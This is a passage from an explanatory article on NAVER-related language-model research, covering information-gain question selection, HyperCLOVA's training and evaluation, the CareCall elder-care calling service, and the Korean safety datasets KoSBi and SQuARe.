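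With information gain as the only reward, the score on new images was 51.6%, compared with 58.8% for the full version under the same settings. Shukla and colleagues concluded, contrary to Lee, that information gain is not the deciding factor. But their experiment doesn't test AQM's claim directly, because they used information gain to train a question writer and estimated it with a guesser that was wrong 35.8% of the time, whereas AQM recomputes it before each question. They called 67.19% the best result so far but left AQM's 72.89% out of their comparison. AQM's task was easier in one respect, since it only had to choose questions from a list.

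Language models have since removed the need for a fixed list of questions or targets. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop much like AQM's to play 20 Questions, though it doesn't cite AQM. A language model proposes possible targets, and the program discards those that conflict with earlier answers. The model then proposes questions and estimates how someone with each target in mind would answer them, and the program asks the question with the highest expected information gain. Both methods use this measure, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed for experiments in 1956.

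This raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask good questions. With GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 45% to 93% on animals and from 45% to 86% on celebrities. Removing the check against earlier answers lowered the success rate on animals to 25%, because the model kept proposing targets those answers had already ruled out.

AQM's formula also subtracts the uncertainty an answer would have even if the target were known. This matters because an answer can be uncertain but irrelevant to the target. Suppose the program wants to learn someone's taste in films. It would be very unsure of their favourite ice cream, but finding out wouldn't help. A method that looks only for uncertain answers would still rate that question highly, and such a method scored 64% on celebrities with GPT-4o.

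Choudhury and colleagues also addressed part of Lee's concern about partners. In some tests, a different language model gave the answers, so the questioner's predictions did not match its partner, but the advantage remained. All the answerers were still programs, including the 200 simulated film fans in a second experiment.

Information gain can also be used to score a questioner that never calculates it. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, had language models identify one of 40 cities, which takes log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits, within 30 questions. One model answered, and another crossed off the cities that each answer excluded. When the questioner could not see the list, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found the city in 8% of games without step-by-step reasoning and in 94% with it. Reasoning raised its average gain from 0.17 to 0.41 bits per question.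 Even without reasoning, its questions yielded 4.95 of the 5.32 bits in an average game, enough to narrow the list almost to a single city, but it seldom named the city.

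## Language models and safety research at NAVER

### AiCall and CareCall

AiCall answers the telephone for small businesses and handles enquiries and reservations. CareCall, which NAVER built on AiCall, makes calls instead. Both products grew out of DUET, the project Lee founded. NAVER and Seoul National University's AI Policy Initiative described two versions of CareCall in an ethics report, first published in Korean in December 2022.

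The first version began in March 2020. Twice a day, it called people whom public health centres were monitoring for COVID-19 and asked about fever and coughs. If someone missed three calls made ten minutes apart, it emailed the official in charge. It made 1.3 million calls for 18 local governments before it closed in March 2022. NAVER and the health centres tightly controlled what it could say.

The second version holds open-ended conversations and can follow up on whatever people mention. It calls middle-aged and older people, mainly those living alone, once or twice a week to ask about meals, sleep and outings. A local official checks on anyone who misses two calls in a row or gives a worrying answer. NAVER first tested it in the Haeundae district of Busan in November 2021, and 38 local governments were using it by October 2022. The company aimed for it to reply within about one second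 of the person finishing a sentence.

### HyperCLOVA

The open conversations depend on HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart of OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI's work on GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a large language model can perform a task from a description and a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. But less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text was Korean.

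*What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of about 560 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 97% of them Korean. Blogs supplied 49% of the text, online communities 15% and news 13%. The team trained models of eight sizes, from 137 million to 82 billion parameters. The largest took 13.4 days to train on 150 billion tokens, using 1,024 graphics processors.

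Korean also needs its own way of dividing text into tokens. GPT-3's method, byte-level byte pair encoding, starts from single bytes, three per Korean character, and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together. Korean attaches grammatical particles directly to nouns. For example, 학교에서 ("at school") is 학교 ("school") plus 에서 ("at"). Merging by frequency alone can produce tokens that straddle the boundary between noun and particle. Kim and colleagues split the text into morphemes, the smallest units of meaning, before merging bytes.

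They tested this on models with 1.3 billion parameters. The new method scored 58.67 on classifying news headlines by topic, against 48.32 for the ordinary byte-level method and 23.94 for one that starts from whole characters. The character-based vocabulary lacked some characters, including one in the Korean word for "project", which made some headlines unintelligible to the model. The new method was slightly worse than the byte-level one at translating Korean into English.

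The table compares the largest HyperCLOVA, given 4 to 70 examples in its prompt, with smaller models trained specifically for each task. Scores are out of 100. F1 balances missed answers against false ones, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Task | HyperCLOVA | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (accuracy) | 88.16 | 89.66 |
| Reading comprehension (exact answers) | 69.27 | 74.04 |
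| News topics (F1) | 72.66 | 82.64 |
| Sentence similarity (F1) | 65.14 | 75.93 |
| English to Korean (BLEU) | 31.83 | 40.41 |
| Korean to English (BLEU) | 10.37 | 40.34 |

HyperCLOVA scored below the specialised model on every task, though only narrowly on film reviews. Kim and colleagues announced a "state-of-the-art" result for in-context learning in Korean, not for these tasks in general. They suspected that HyperCLOVA translated very poorly into English because its training text contained too little English.

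A technique called p-tuning did better. It keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra numbers that are fed in with the prompt. Using p-tuning, a HyperCLOVA model with 39 billion parameters scored 93.0% on film reviews, compared with 91.1% for the best specialised model. A version with 13 billion parameters scored 90.7% after training on only 4,000 examples, while the specialised model had used 150,000.

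HyperCLOVA Studio, a web interface to the model, let NAVER's designers build a prototype in a few hours without writing code. One designer spent less than ten minutes preparing five example titles for online sales events. Nine judges then compared HyperCLOVA's titles with those by human experts. They preferred HyperCLOVA's in 33.3% of comparisons and the experts' in 31.1%, and called the rest a tie. Designers also found that they could give a chatbot a personality with a line or two of description and a few sample dialogues, an idea CareCall's developers soon used.

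Lee is one of three equal first authors, with Boseop Kim and HyoungSeok Kim, on a paper with 37 authors. That implies a leading role, but the paper does not list individual contributions, so no particular component can be credited to him.

### Which training text makes in-context learning possible

Lee's contribution is clearer in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning* (2022), an 11-author study on which he and Seongjin Shin are equal first authors. They and their colleagues examined how much HyperCLOVA's ability depended on the kind of text in its training corpus. They trained separate models on seven parts of the corpus and on several combinations of these parts. Most of the models had 1.3 billion parameters, and all used the same vocabulary. They then gave each model a few examples of a task in its prompt.

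| Training text | Tokens (billions) | Film reviews | Reading comprehension | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 150 | 84.59 | 56.17 | 59.57 |
| Blogs | 150 | 83.50 | 50.74 | 60.68 |
| Online communities | 82.5 | 57.77 | 3.12 | 11.04 |
| News | 73.1 | 50.72 | 0.14 | 14.36 |
| Questions and answers | 27.0 | 54.73 | 4.85 | 9.23 |
| Encyclopedias | 1.7 | 53.81 | 0.71 | 27.99 |
| Questions and answers + encyclopedias | 28.7 | 59.17 | 42.09 | 42.84 |
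| Online communities + news | 150 | 54.15 | 8.95 | 8.19 |
| Always the commonest answer | – | 50.35 | 0 | 8.26 |

Training on blogs alone worked almost as well as training on the whole corpus, while training on news and online communities gave results close to guessing. The amount of data does not explain the difference, because training on a random sample of 6 billion tokens from the whole corpus gave a reading comprehension score of 36.72, four times the score from 150 billion tokens of community posts and news.

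The main finding was that training on two kinds of text together can produce an ability that neither produces alone. Adding 1.7 billion tokens of encyclopedias to the question-and-answer text raised the reading comprehension score from 4.85 to 42.09. Shin and colleagues suggest that predicting varied text amounts to practising many different tasks, which prepares a model for new ones. The model trained only on encyclopedias failed partly because its small corpus led it to overfit (memorise its training text), which makes it a weak comparison.

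Training a model on text about the same subject as a task helped less than one might expect. The model trained on news was poor at sorting headlines when its prompt contained examples. With no examples it scored 48.03, above the 42.79 of the model trained on all the data, so it had evidently learned about news but not how to use examples.

The study also cast doubt on the common practice of judging a model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. Perplexity and accuracy improved together as a single model trained, but perplexity was a poor guide for comparing models trained on different text. The community model had the second-lowest perplexity of the seven but could not learn from examples. It is unclear whether these results hold for much larger models, because at 6.9 billion parameters the team tested only the effect of corpus size, not the choice of sources.

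### Keeping CareCall in its role

A chatbot that can talk about anything can say things that a telephone service should not. In *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models*, Bae, Kwak and colleagues (2022) worked on this problem for a chatbot that phones older people. Lee is the sixth of seven authors. The team released its data as the "CareCall corpus".

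They began by writing a role for the chatbot, which had to be polite and remain an AI that makes phone calls. It could not offer to go for a walk or invite the person home, because it has no body. It could not promise to play a song or ring the person's daughter, because it had no such functions. It could not bring up the weather or the date, which it had no way of knowing, but it could agree if the other person mentioned them.

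No suitable conversations existed to train on, so the team produced them in three steps:

1. People wrote 250 sample dialogues. A large language model used these as examples and generated 25,000 more, playing both the chatbot and the older person.
2. Annotators marked the first line in each dialogue that broke the role. The lines just before it became positive examples, the marked line became a negative one, and the team discarded everything after it. Only 30.4% of the generated lines survived. Checking a dialogue took about 88 seconds, compared with about 1,170 to write one.
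3. Annotators then chatted with a trained system. Whenever it broke the role, they pressed a "Fix" button to get another reply. This gave 1,623 further dialogues, and the share of replies that needed fixing served as an error rate.

Bae and colleagues compared several ways of using these examples. The simplest used a classifier to block bad replies and changed the subject with a prepared question. Another picked each reply from a list filtered in advance, which was safe but failed when nothing on the list fit.

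A third method trains a model to write its own replies, using both kinds of example. Its loss is

L = −Σ log p(y⁺) − α Σ log(1 − p(y⁻))

where y⁺ stands for the tokens of good replies, y⁻ for those of bad ones, and α for the weight given to the bad ones. The first term rewards the model for making good replies likely. The second, called unlikelihood training, penalises it for making bad ones likely. A token in a bad reply costs 2.3 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.1.

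The last design, Retrieve-fail-Generate, combines the second and third. It searches the filtered list for a reply and writes a new one only if none is good enough. To decide, it can score each candidate several times with random units switched off, then subtract the variance of the scores from their mean, which ranks replies with less consistent scores lower. The team reported that its models broke the role considerably less often than a model guided only by a prompt, and that their conversation quality remained competitive.

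The commercial service works in much the same way. According to NAVER, CareCall retrieves 20 possible replies from about 150,000, checks them, and generates new ones if none is suitable.

### Loneliness, mistaken identity, health advice and privacy

The ethics report discusses the objection that calls from a machine might worsen the isolation they are meant to relieve. NAVER replied that CareCall listens and expresses sympathy, and cited a survey in Haeundae in which 89.9% of respondents felt comforted and 94.9% wanted to continue. The survey leaves the objection largely unanswered, because the report gives no sample size and feeling comforted after a call does not show that someone will be less lonely months later.

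A second concern was that people might mistake CareCall for a human. Officials explain the service when someone signs up, and CareCall replies that it is an AI if asked its age or gender. But NAVER decided against a reminder on every call because this could spoil the emotional benefit. The risk may have grown with a "Remember" function, which lets CareCall ask, for example, whether last week's back pain has improved. Testers felt closer to the service with this function. Lee, Bae and others also studied such memory and found that removing outdated notes made a chatbot more engaging than keeping them all.

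Because health came up in many conversations, the developers prioritized human-written dialogues to reduce the risk of bad advice. They also planned to retrain the system promptly when they found a harmful reply. For privacy, NAVER asks for separate consent to process health information, encrypts voice recordings and limits what CareCall remembers to general facts. These are the company's descriptions of its own safeguards, and the report does not measure how often they fail.

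### Hwaran Lee and the Korean safety datasets

Hwaran Lee led much of NAVER's later research on safety. She received a doctorate in electrical engineering from KAIST in 2018, worked at SK Telecom and joined NAVER's Language Research team in March 2021. According to her CV (Hwaran Lee, 2025), she led that team from April 2023 to February 2025, probably succeeding Sang-Woo Lee. She also led the safety team for HyperCLOVA X from April 2023 to June 2024. She became an assistant professor at Sogang University in March 2025.

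According to her CV, the two Lees co-wrote a 2022 paper on keeping a language model's knowledge up to date, a subject close to his doctorate. In 2023 they and Ha published a paper with four others on more efficient red teaming, the deliberate testing of a model for harmful outputs.

Hwaran Lee and Ha co-authored KoSBi and SQuARe, the group's two best-known safety datasets. Sang-Woo Lee was not an author of either, but he has an indirect connection to them. HyperCLOVA generated the text for both datasets and people then labelled it, an approach he had helped to develop for CareCall.

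*KoSBi* (Hwaran Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) is a social bias dataset of 34,214 pairs of a context and a following sentence, covering 72 groups. Some of its categories, such as marital status and home region, matter more in South Korea than in the United States, whose datasets researchers usually borrow. The team trained a classifier on the labelled pairs, had language models write eight continuations for each context, and kept the one the classifier rated safest. This cut the share of biased output by 16.47 percentage points on average across two sizes of HyperCLOVA and GPT-3.

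Hwaran Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) used Korean news headlines to generate 49,000 sensitive questions, with acceptable and unacceptable answers, for the *SQuARe* dataset. The dataset covers questions that can draw harmful answers even when the user means no harm, such as whether to invest in Samsung or which religion is right. An acceptable answer had to be harmless without dodging the question. The same kind of filtering raised the share of acceptable answers by about 25 percentage points for HyperCLOVA and 16 for GPT-3, but 20.8% of HyperCLOVA's filtered answers were still unacceptable.

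The labels in KoSBi and SQuARe are uncertain. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, annotator agreement was 0.459 on whether a KoSBi context was safe and only 0.256 on whether a sentence was. For SQuARe, it was 0.45 on whether a question was sensitive and 0.30 on whether an answer was acceptable. Both teams had deliberately selected borderline cases, which lowers agreement, and Hwaran Lee and colleagues argued that disagreement reflects real differences of opinion. But a filter trained on majority votes loses those differences. The SQuARe classifier also made errors, matching the human label only 74.6% of the time.

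### HyperCLOVA X

NAVER Cloud's article on Futurium presents KoSBi as one of the resources that make HyperCLOVA X safer, but the published KoSBi tests used the earlier HyperCLOVA. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes separate tests with 305 attempts to provoke a harmful reply, in which the smaller of two models failed 5.93% of the time and the larger 7.42%. NAVER's rules for the model also prohibit "self-anthropomorphism", meaning claims to human feelings or relationships that could mislead users. Such claims were already a worry with CareCall.

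Sang-Woo Lee's role in HyperCLOVA X is not established. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) credits a Sungwoo Lee, but the names differ, so this is not evidence that Sang-Woo Lee took part. In January 2026, NAVER's newest reports covered *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), both much smaller than the 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA of 2021.

### Published views on risk

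Lee was a co-author of the HyperCLOVA paper (Kim and colleagues, September 2021), which listed misuse, bias and the energy used in training as dangers of language models. Its main example was Luda, a Korean chatbot. Users had subjected Luda to sexual abuse, it had made offensive remarks about gender and race, and its developer had not properly removed private information from its data. For HyperCLOVA, the team masked details such as telephone and bank account numbers in the training text. They also proposed filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

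They argued that such models had a major benefit in letting people without technical training create AI systems. They called for "strong efforts" to reduce the harms while keeping this benefit, and did not conclude that companies should stop building the models. In April 2022, Shin and colleagues added that training on less text could save energy, but that favouring one source could build that source's biases into a model.

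Both statements are joint, and neither discusses regulation. Lee's conference talks listed on Underline present technical papers, not opinions on AI policy.
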